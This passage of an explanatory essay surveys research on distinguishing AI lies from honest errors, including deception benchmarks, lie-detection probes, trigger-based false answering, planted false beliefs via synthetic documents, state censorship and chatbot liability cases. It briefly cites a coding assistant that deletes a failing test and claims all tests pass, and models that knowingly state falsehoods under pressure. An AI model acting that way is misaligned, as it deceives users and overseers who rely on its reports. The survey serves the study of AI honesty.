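If the chatbot always answers 1887, the answer is probably a mistake rather than a lie. It may have learned the date from an unreliable website, but a gap in its training data could have the same effect. If many similar hotels in the data opened in 1887, it might always give that year for a hotel the data doesn't cover.

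If the dates vary without any pattern, the chatbot is probably guessing. The date in the brochure is convenient for the owner, but so were some of the dates the chatbot gave when nobody stood to gain.

If the chatbot gives the right date every time except in the brochure, it may be lying. The evaluator can test this by changing the incentive, for example by asking for another brochure and mentioning that guests now prefer hotels from the 1920s. If the chatbot then gives the correct date, 1926, its answer seems to depend on what would help the owner. If it still writes 1887, something else about brochures may be causing the error.

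If the chatbot gives the wrong date only when the question's wording changes, it has made an error despite knowing the right date. As far as the evaluator can tell, nobody gains from its answer.

One set of answers isn't enough to tell a mistake from a lie, because random errors can produce the same pattern as a lie. If a chatbot has an 80% chance of giving the right date in any setting, it has about a 10% chance (0.8³ × 0.2) of giving it three times in a row and then getting it wrong in the brochure. Asking for many brochures helps only if the evaluator looks at how often the false date appears, because the same chatbot would get at least one of ten brochures wrong 89% of the time.

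Ren and colleagues used a stricter version of MASK in which they gave the model each pressure prompt ten times and recorded a lie if it lied even once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%. This is a sensible measure for someone who wants a model that never says anything false under pressure, but it is more likely to count an occasional slip as a lie.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) use a similar comparison in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*. Their example of deception is a model that correctly names Intel as the developer of the first commercial microprocessor, but switches to AMD whenever the user claims to be a loyal AMD customer. The model may have switched to please the user, but it could also have taken the remark as a hint about the answer.

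In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues looked for deception when the prompt contains no incentive for it. They gave 16 models puzzles about who can contact whom, in which a message may have to pass through a long chain of people. One score measures whether a model favours one kind of answer, for example by assuming that broken chains are complete. The other measures how often it gets a long puzzle wrong but correctly answers a simpler question about it. For most models, both scores rose as the puzzles became harder.

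Wu and colleagues accept that neither score is enough by itself, because a preference for one answer could be a systematic error and failing only the harder question could reflect a lack of ability. They regard high scores on both as strong evidence of deception. But a model would also score high on both if it filled in a missing link in a long chain by mistake, then correctly reported the link as missing when asked about it alone.

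### What happens if you supply the missing fact?

The evaluator can also give the chatbot a document with the right opening date and ask again. If the answer changes from 1887 to 1926, that suggests the chatbot lacked the correct date, but doesn't prove it.

A chatbot that had been lying might also change its answer, because the user has now seen the right date and would notice the lie. Or the chatbot may have already known the date and only needed a reminder, as in an error despite knowledge. A chatbot that sticks to 1887 isn't necessarily lying either, since it may have missed the date in a long document or relied more on its training than on the document.

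The test is more informative if the chatbot has the right date but the reader doesn't. The evaluator can put the date in private instructions, then ask for a brochure that will help the owner fill the hotel. If the brochure says 1887, missing information can't explain the error. One group of MASK prompts similarly gives the model the relevant facts privately, in a situation that encourages it to tell the user something else. Ren and colleagues skip the questions about belief in these cases because the prompt already contains the answer.

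This rules out ignorance as an explanation but doesn't establish an intention to deceive, because the model may have treated the whole situation as a story.

### Why it is hard to label a lie

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the clear examples of honest and deceptive behaviour needed to test a deception detector. To label a reply as strategic deception, an evaluator has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

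With people and animals, we can often work out what they believe from what they want, or the reverse. If a dog wants food and goes to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. With a language model, we may be unsure of both. A chatbot that writes 1887 in the brochure may believe the hotel opened in 1926 and want to please the owner, or it may believe 1887 and want to be accurate. People can also reveal a lie by acting against what they say, but a chatbot that only talks has few opportunities to do so.

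Role-play makes the problem worse. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that the documents were secure, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, beginning "I snap to attention". MASK would count this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation, and a novelist who writes such a scene isn't lying.

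Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether various prompts were likely to come from real use. Three of the four rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked what job the writer of a MASK prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher. These results don't show that a model assesses whether a prompt is realistic when nobody asks it to. Asking whether the prompts were likely to come from real use may also have encouraged the models to look for signs of a test.

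A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, which an evaluator could easily label as a lie. But Gemini usually kept to this answer under further questioning, and gave it up only when they presented convincing evidence or used much more forceful prompts. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, it almost always identified itself as Gemini when told to stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was an honest mistake.

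The hotel brochure could have the same effect. If the owner's instructions mention "our Victorian heritage", the chatbot may treat this as evidence that the hotel opened before 1901. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid such hints by leaving out prompts that claim to present new evidence. But an evaluator can't always tell whether a model's belief has changed or the model is keeping up a lie, because it may answer further questions with more lies.

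### Can an evaluator avoid these problems?

Smith and colleagues discuss several ways around the problem. They consider them useful but not sufficient.

An evaluator can look for statements that the model knows to be false, without asking whether it intends to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce in an experiment than intentional deception, but the evaluator still needs to know what the model believes and decide whether a line spoken by a fictional character counts.

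An evaluator can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If the chatbot writes "The hotel opened in 1926, but I'll say 1887 because the owner wants it to sound Victorian", the evaluator has little reason to doubt that the date is a lie. Smith and colleagues accept this kind of evidence for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down.

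But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the absence of a written plan to deceive doesn't prove that the answer is honest. An evaluator who treats it as proof will label a lie as honest whenever the model didn't write down its plan, and a detector tested on those labels may turn out to recognise only lies that were planned in writing. Future models may be able to plan a deception without writing anything, or may write their reasoning in a code that people can't read.

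Researchers could also train a model to hold a belief they have chosen, but they would still have to check that it holds that belief. Studying models that take actions as well as answer questions may help more. If a programming assistant deletes a failing test and tells the user that all the tests passed, its actions give some evidence of what it knew. But the behavior could still be a habit learned in training rather than a plan to deceive the user.

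A detector that works on simple lies may also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but without clear examples of strategic deception, nobody can test it.

### A labelling scheme that leaves out mistakes

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) uses a chatbot's written reasoning to identify deception, and explicitly excludes ordinary errors. Another model reads the question, the chatbot's reasoning and answer, and the correct answer. It labels a reply deceptive only if there is evidence of an attempt to mislead someone, and labels doubtful cases as not deceptive. The false date in the brochure would count as an error if the chatbot's reasoning was "I think the hotel opened in 1887", but as deception if the reasoning showed that the chatbot knew the right date and chose the false one to attract guests.

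The labels agreed well with human annotators' labels. In tests on three models with MASK prompts, between 8% and 27% of replies counted as deceptive even when the instructions didn't ask for false answers. The scheme avoids treating mistakes as lies, but it can miss deception that a model doesn't write down.

Asad and colleagues also asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct and how firmly it could defend that answer. When models gave deceptive answers, they often said the answers were unlikely to be true but that they could defend them firmly. This helps to separate lies from mistaken beliefs, because a sincerely mistaken model should say its answer is probably true. It is less helpful for separating lies from guesses, since a model that guesses should also say its answer is unlikely to be true.

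When models were not instructed to answer falsely, this stated probability distinguished deceptive replies from others with an AUC of at most 0.89. It worked less well on some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained a trigger, such as a woman's name. These models said that their false answers were probably correct, so an evaluator relying on this measure would take the answers for honest mistakes. Smith and colleagues point out that such training may even change which answer a model takes to be right when the trigger appears.

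### Measuring behaviour without asking about belief

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, avoid questions about belief. Their test has 3,000 questions, split equally among invented things, events after a model's training data ended, very obscure facts, and details missing from a document in the prompt. The models should lack the answers, except for some of the obscure facts. The researchers sort the replies into abstentions, cautious answers, unqualified right answers and unqualified wrong ones.

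The evaluation then combines three scores. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It abstains on 50, answers 10 cautiously, and answers the other 40 without qualification, getting 5 right and 35 wrong. It scores 0.60 for restraint, because it abstained or was cautious 60 times, and 0.65 for avoiding unqualified false claims, because it made 35 of them. The third score measures how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it gives an unqualified answer.

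The overall scores of 14 models ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, but almost all the models did nearly perfectly when a document in the prompt contained the answer. The low scores therefore came from how the models responded when they didn't have the answer, not from an inability to read and report a fact.

Şenol and colleagues measure what they call "epistemic honesty", which is different from honesty in MASK. A chatbot that believes a false date for an obscure battle and states it without qualification is honest according to MASK but loses points on their test. The test can identify models that often answer confidently when they don't know, but not a model that knows the right answer and conceals it, because the questions mostly ask for things the model can't know.

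### What do probes read?

An evaluator with access to a model's internal activations can train a probe, a small classifier that looks for patterns in them. Simhi and colleagues found that probes could distinguish, much better than chance, between correct answers, errors made because the model lacked the knowledge, and errors made even though it had the knowledge. The activations therefore contain some information about which kind of error a model is making, but detecting an intention to deceive is harder.

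Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on pairs of prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. Both prompts were paired with the same reply, for example a sentence beginning "The blue whale is the". The probes received activations only from before the end of the reply, so they couldn't rely on whether the finished sentence was true. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes detect an intention to deceive, but the probes learned to distinguish the two instructions, which isn't necessarily the same as detecting intent.

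When the researchers trained and tested a probe on examples from the same dataset, it was almost perfect, with an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. A probe trained with the standard pair of prompts had an average AUC of 0.689 on the same ten datasets. On MASK questions about well-known facts, its AUC was 0.374, worse than chance. A probe with a near-perfect score may therefore have learned something that happens to separate the honest and deceptive examples in one dataset, rather than a general sign of lying.

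von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for three such shortcuts. In one test, they asked for a sum such as 7 + 6 and told the model to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this rule, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. A probe that has learned to recognise obedience instead of truth will prefer the false answer. In the other tests, the false answer was more probable given the preceding text, or it matched what the character played by the model believed. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests, although a new probe that the researchers designed passed all of them.

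The researchers also tested the probes on 8,916 replies, half of them from models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the model was only playing a part. This is a reasonable choice for detecting false statements, but the labels don't show whether the model was trying to deceive anyone.

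They also left out every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so their data contain no honest mistakes. To test whether a probe can tell a lie from a mistake, researchers would have to include questions to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

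## What if people create the gap on purpose?

Suppose the owner of the Grand Hotel, which opened in 1926, wants guests to think it is Victorian. He could persuade the local newspaper and library to delete every page that gives the right date, so that a chatbot has to guess. He could set up his own chatbot, using a model that has learned the right date, and train it to answer 1887. Or he could publish many fake articles online about an opening in 1887, so that models learn the false date as fact.

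The owner intends to mislead guests in every case, but only the chatbot he trained himself contradicts what it learned. The others are guessing or sincerely mistaken. An evaluator asking about intent to deceive therefore has to specify whose intent she means, because someone else may have planned a chatbot's honest mistake.

### When a government controls the sources

A government can influence a model without dealing with the company that makes it, by influencing what people publish. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined this in six studies. It started with about 730,000 Chinese news articles that either followed a script from the central government or appeared on Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus of web text, it found 3.1 million documents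 that shared long passages with these articles. That is 1.64% of the Chinese documents, and about 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

To test what such text does to a model, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model whose training data had included little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media about similar topics, and a third on other Chinese web text. When asked in Chinese about China's politics, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other texts had weaker effects. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is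 an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on other web text answered that it is, while the version trained on scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

Researchers outside the companies can't repeat this experiment on ChatGPT or Claude, so Waight and colleagues compared these chatbots' answers in different languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and the other in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time when the question wasn't about China.

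The researchers also looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its main language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more often the chatbots described its government more favourably in the local language than in English. These tests date from 2023 and 2024, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5. Messing, one of the researchers, found that newer models complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media more often than older ones did.

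The Llama experiment is good evidence that scripted text can cause a favourable slant. The comparisons between languages are weaker evidence, because people who write in Chinese may describe China more favourably for reasons unrelated to the state. A favourable answer isn't necessarily false, so these studies don't measure how many false beliefs result.

The experiment also tested only the effect of a government adding text, whereas censorship removes it. Pan and Xu (2026) point out in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that decades of online censorship have left some information, such as reports of protests, largely absent from Chinese web text. A model trained on this text may learn a lot about official meetings and little about protests, even if its developers removed nothing themselves.

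The officials who scripted the articles wanted to influence readers, but probably weren't thinking of chatbots. Waight and colleagues believe the effect on models has so far been unintentional, and write that the mechanism "does not necessarily require intent". They worry that governments will now start publishing with chatbots in mind. They expect the influence to be strongest in languages that have little training text and are spoken mainly in one country. State media already supply much of the text in some languages, including up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

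### When a model has learned the facts but doesn't state them

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 cover both a model's training data and its output. They prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must train their models on lawful data and must screen and retrain them to prevent illegal content.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. The five models from outside China refused at most 2.8% of the time. The two groups differed less in how often their answers were completely inaccurate, at 8% to 22% for the Chinese models and 6% to 10% for the others.

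One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The model may have guessed because it had never learned who he was, much like the invented meanings of "PGGB", or it may have learned not to talk about him.

Pan and Xu tested whether gaps in Chinese text could explain the difference between Chinese and foreign models. If so, the Chinese models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between the two groups. The two groups also behaved more alike on 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu conclude that government rules may be an important cause, although their study is observational and can't prove it.

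These results still don't show whether the models hold the facts, because removing sensitive documents in every language before training might produce the same pattern. According to a Chinese regulator's report cited by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages.

A political slant isn't enough to show censorship either. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. Models from different regions differed in how favourably they described these figures, but so did American models.

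*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence that some censored models hold the facts. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models from China 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model's answers and verified by another model.

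In ten answers to each question, the smaller Qwen3 model conveyed 26% of these facts. The researchers then fine-tuned it on honest answers about subjects unrelated to the censored topics, and the figure rose to 73%. The model must therefore have learned the additional facts before this fine-tuning. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that the model's developers had trained it to suppress those facts.

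The remaining 27% of the facts may be missing from the model, or it may still be suppressing them. The 73% figure also doesn't measure how much censored models know in general, because the researchers preferred questions that Qwen sometimes answered truthfully. The developers' training data isn't public, so some of the false answers may have come from official accounts that were in the pretraining data alongside true ones.

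### Can a probe tell suppression from ignorance?

The MASK benchmark identifies a model's beliefs from its answers to neutral questions, on the assumption that any pressure to lie comes from the prompt. With a censored model, the pressure comes from training, so it affects the answers to neutral questions too. If the model gives the official version every time, MASK will record that version as the model's belief and score the model as honest.

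A probe reads the model's internal activations, so it might detect a difference that doesn't show in the answers. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 conversations whose text shows whether the model's last reply contains a knowing falsehood. They then tested the probes on answers that five Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, gave to Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions. After each answer, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score for the reply "Yes" with its score for "No".

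All four types of probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUC of at least 0.98 on every model with at least 9 billion parameters. On the smallest Qwen model, which has 2 billion parameters, the AUCs were between 0.61 and 0.80.

If a model had never learned the facts and believed the official version, a probe that detects belief should score its false answers like its true ones. The high AUCs therefore suggest that the larger models learned the facts and give answers that contradict them. The smallest model may have learned fewer of the facts, but the probes also did worse on small models in other tests, so its result is hard to interpret.

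This is an inference, because Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't test a model known to lack the facts. A probe might instead respond to the style of official statements. To test this, researchers could train a model on the same official text after removing every document that contradicts it from the training data. If the probe still flagged the model's false answers, it would be detecting something other than suppressed knowledge.

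The test also excluded answers that weren't clear-cut, which made up 81% to 92% of each model's answers. Depending on the model, the truthful answers came from 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, so the probes' scores may partly reflect differences between topics.

Even a model that contradicts facts it has learned may repeat the official version because it was trained to, without any aim to mislead. Its developers may not want to mislead anyone either, and may only be following the law. In that case, the officials who wrote the law decided that users shouldn't get the facts.

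### How firmly can a model believe a planted falsehood?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims in language models, mostly one at a time. One was that people should bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents set in a world where the claim is true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

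Besides repeating the claim, the model used the false temperature when the researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven. The claim also affected its answers to less direct questions, such as how much a bakery should budget for oven maintenance.

The researchers then challenged the model by telling it that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. This reduced its belief in the planted claims only slightly. They also had another language model argue against the claims over four turns, but the fine-tuned model usually kept its position and often tried to persuade its opponent. Giving a different model more time to reason didn't help much either. In one case, it noted that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

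When the researchers put the false claim in a model's instructions instead of training the model on documents, it also used the claim in its answers but often abandoned it when challenged. Training didn't implant every claim equally firmly. A model that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

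The researchers also used probes to test whether the model represented the planted claims as true. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. But the results were similar when the claim appeared only in the instructions, so an evaluator can't rely on these probes alone to tell a firm belief from a shallow one.

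In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained new probes to separate the false claims from the true ones. The probes detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. The model had no earlier knowledge for those claims to contradict.

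A probe that detects a planted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that wording. If a plausible claim passes all these tests, an evaluator who examines only the model will probably conclude that it made an honest mistake. She would have to examine the training data to discover that someone planted the claim.

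Slocum and colleagues did this as safety research and had full control of the fine-tuning. The hotel owner would have a harder task because he would need to get his articles into a company's training data, where they would be a tiny part of the text. Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment showed that a model can fail to learn facts even from heavily repeated text. But the owner's claim is plausible, and few other texts would contradict it.

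### Gaps that protect people

People may also create a gap for good reasons. For example, a developer might remove papers on how to make viruses more contagious from the pretraining data so that the model can't help someone build a weapon. Training the model to refuse such questions instead may not be enough, because Casademunt and colleagues recovered many suppressed facts with simple methods, and someone might do the same with dangerous ones.

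It may be hard to remove only the dangerous facts. Nadkarni and colleagues completely stopped OLMo 2 from learning facts such as Greece's capital only when they replaced every document that mentioned either Athens or Greece. If dangerous biology works the same way, a narrow filter will leave some of it in the model, while a broad one will also remove information that doctors need.

A filter can also protect users from propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the language model's developers filtered Russian text by source and topic. Russian law suppresses views that contradict the government's position, for example on LGBT rights, so Russian web pages on these subjects are likely to give only one side. Removing those pages reduces the government's influence on the model, but it doesn't restore what Russian writers would have published without these restrictions.

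Whether a protective gap misleads anyone depends on how the model answers questions about the missing material. Suppose a vaccine researcher asks about a study that the developer left out of the training data. She won't form a false belief if the model replies that it has no information on the subject, but she probably will if it invents a result or presents the few studies it was trained on as the whole field.

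The developer in this example wants the model to lack information about the subject but isn't trying to make the researcher believe something false, so this isn't deception on the traditional definition. Chisholm and Feehan's definition also covers people who allow others to form a false belief, so it could apply to a developer who knows that the model gives made-up answers about the missing subject and does nothing.

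Planting false information is harder to defend than leaving information out. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), cited by Slocum and colleagues, explored using invented documents to corrupt a model's knowledge of subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses. A weapon builder who trusts such a model gets wrong instructions, but an honest researcher may also get wrong answers, and has no reason to doubt them.

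### Is it enough to tell users?

A developer can publish a list of the subjects it filtered without revealing anything dangerous. The list helps evaluators and companies that build products on the model, but most users will never read it. The vaccine researcher needs the warning when she gets her answer, so the developer also has to train the model to say it lacks information on those subjects, and check that it does so. The tests with invented concepts showed that a model can't be relied on to detect the gap by itself.

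Users are also unlikely to notice an undisclosed gap. Pan and Xu point out that a chatbot usually gives some reply, such as an apology or a wrong answer, so its censorship is less obvious than a blocked web page. When they asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. A tourist would have little reason to suspect censorship. Companies outside China that build products on a Chinese model may pass on its restrictions without realising it.

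Developers also can't disclose a gap they don't know about. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state-coordinated articles came from a known government or news website. A developer that identified state media in its corpus by web address would miss most of this text, and no list of sources can show which articles a censor deleted before anyone collected them.

A general warning that some answers may be wrong isn't much use against planted falsehoods. Someone who runs the smart oven's software may never see the temperature in the code or think to check it. The developer would have to say which claim is false or remove it from the model. The hotel owner doesn't want to reveal that he invented the articles about 1887, and the company whose chatbot repeats the date may not know it is false.

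## Who is responsible when nobody meant to mislead?

Suppose a guest pays extra to stay at the Grand Hotel because its chatbot told her that the building is Victorian, and then learns that it opened in 1926. If the owner planted the false date, she can accuse him of fraud. If he trusted a chatbot that was guessing, she probably can't. She may still be able to get her money back, though, because many other legal claims over false information don't require an intention to mislead.

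### What the law asks about state of mind

The classic English definition of fraud comes from *Derry v Peek*, which the House of Lords decided in 1889. The directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to run its trams by steam, but it still needed official consent, which it didn't get. An investor sued the directors and lost, because they had honestly believed what they wrote. A false statement is fraudulent only if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it is true, or is reckless about whether it is true, so carelessness isn't enough.

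Like Carson's definition of deceiving, this covers a speaker who has no idea whether a claim is true. But a court looks at what the people running the company believed, not at what the model represented. An owner might be reckless if they publish whatever the chatbot writes without caring whether it is right, but not if they believe it is right.

A speaker can be liable for negligent misrepresentation without meaning to mislead, if they owed someone reasonable care and failed to take it. Product liability can go further and make a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product causes, no matter how careful the manufacturer was.

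| Legal claim | What the claimant must show about the company's state of mind | Is honest ignorance a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud (England) | It knew the statement was false, didn't believe it or was reckless | Yes, unless it was reckless |
| Defamation of a public figure (US) | It knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was | Yes |
| Negligent misrepresentation (Canada) | Only that it failed to take reasonable care | Only if the ignorance was reasonable |
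| Deceptive practice (US consumer policy) | Nothing | No |
| Product liability (EU) | Nothing | No, with a possible exception for defects that nobody could have discovered |

### Deception in American consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the American ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is important enough to affect their choices or conduct. This test does not consider the seller's intention, and the FTC (2016) repeated it without adding an intent requirement.

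Intention can still make a case easier to prove. If a seller meant an advertisement to convey a certain message, the FTC presumes that consumers could reasonably understand it that way. It also presumes that a false claim matters to consumers if the seller knew, or should have known, that it was false.

The FTC's policy covers true statements that mislead by omission. Suppose an online pharmacy's chatbot lists two of a medicine's six side effects as if there were no others. The FTC would ask what a reasonable customer would conclude from the whole exchange, and it generally treats omissions about health and safety as important. But it doesn't treat every omission as deceptive. In one case it dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers assumed local people had made them.

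Another rule, especially relevant to untested gaps, is that a factual claim in an advertisement usually implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, so the claim is deceptive if there are none. If a developer advertises a chatbot as 95% accurate on medical questions without testing it on any, the developer's sincere confidence is no excuse. Under the policy, routine disclaimers in small print may not correct the misleading message either.

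The policy concerns what businesses tell consumers about products and services, so it doesn't make every hallucination illegal. It fits a shop's chatbot describing kettles, or a developer describing its own chatbot, much better than a chatbot giving the wrong birthday for a councillor.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

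The dispute went to a small-claims body in British Columbia. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) sets out what Moffatt had to prove for negligent misrepresentation:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- The information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- Air Canada was negligent in giving it.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- Relying on it caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity rather than part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost.

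The ruling has limited weight. In a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care but did not examine how the chatbot was built or tested.

The case also didn't establish a gap in training data. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and the law firm McMillan's article *A Word of Caution* points out that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. Moffatt showed only a false output, which was enough because a customer who relies on a company's chatbot suffers the same loss whether the chatbot lacked the right policy, misread it or followed an outdated script.

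### The radio host and the invented embezzlement

A gap in the data is much clearer in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a court in the US state of Georgia decided in May 2025. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes how the error arose. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun rights group had filed against an official in Washington state. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them correctly. When he gave it a link to the whole document, it replied that it couldn't open links. After he tried twice more, it produced a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The real complaint contained no such accusation.

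ChatGPT also gave Riehl a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, well before anyone filed the lawsuit, so the complaint couldn't have been in the training data. But the prompt didn't include it either, as in the case of the user who forgets to attach a contract. The correct summaries suggest that ChatGPT could do the task when the prompt included the text, but they don't explain why its answer accused Walters in particular.

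Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost on three grounds. First, the judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, had seen repeated disclaimers, and had been told that ChatGPT couldn't read the document. ChatGPT's statements that it lacked the information therefore helped OpenAI, even though it then answered anyway.

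Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that releasing a product OpenAI knew would hallucinate was negligent. The judge, quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, replied that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise an AI company would be liable for every error "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability rather than negligence. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none.

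As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), this required clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statements were false or likely to be false. Nobody at OpenAI could have known about this particular output, and the fact that everyone there knew ChatGPT sometimes made things up didn't meet that standard.

The third ground was that Walters couldn't recover any damages. He admitted he had suffered no harm. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

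Goldman considers the case so weak that it gives little guidance for stronger ones. He is also wary of judging OpenAI by its industry's practices, because a company that size largely sets them. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects that the reasoning about disclaimers may be harder to defend as people trust chatbots more. In England, Walters would probably have failed for a different reason. Claimants there must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if the only reader didn't believe the accusation.

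### Two rulings from 2026

A German court took a stricter view of disclaimers. *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces a report on a temporary injunction from the Regional Court of Munich. Google's AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps, and Google didn't respond appropriately when the publishers demanded that it stop. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements because they made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources.

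Google argued that users could check those sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this, holding that being able to disprove a statement through further research doesn't usually remove liability for it. The court ordered Google to stop but did not award damages.

The Munich case involved no known gap in training data. The court found that the AI had mixed up information about the publishers with information about other, genuinely dubious companies. More text about the publishers might have helped, but nobody appears to have tested that.

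In the United States, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google because, according to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, the company's chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and of having a criminal record. On 24 July 2026, Google lost its bid to end the case early, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling requires Google to defend itself but does not find it liable. The available accounts describe false outputs but do not establish what was in the training data.

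Starbuck may face the same "actual malice" requirement as Walters. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) calls Starbuck's theory for meeting it "sensational" because it involves chatbot output that allegedly revealed what Google knew. That output would need independent support, since it could itself be a hallucination.

A complaint is more dependable evidence of what a company knew. A developer may know only that its model makes mistakes until someone complains about a particular one, which the developer can then try to stop. Mondaq therefore advises people who sue over AI output to gather evidence that the errors were repeated and that they notified the company.

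### What EU law requires of training data

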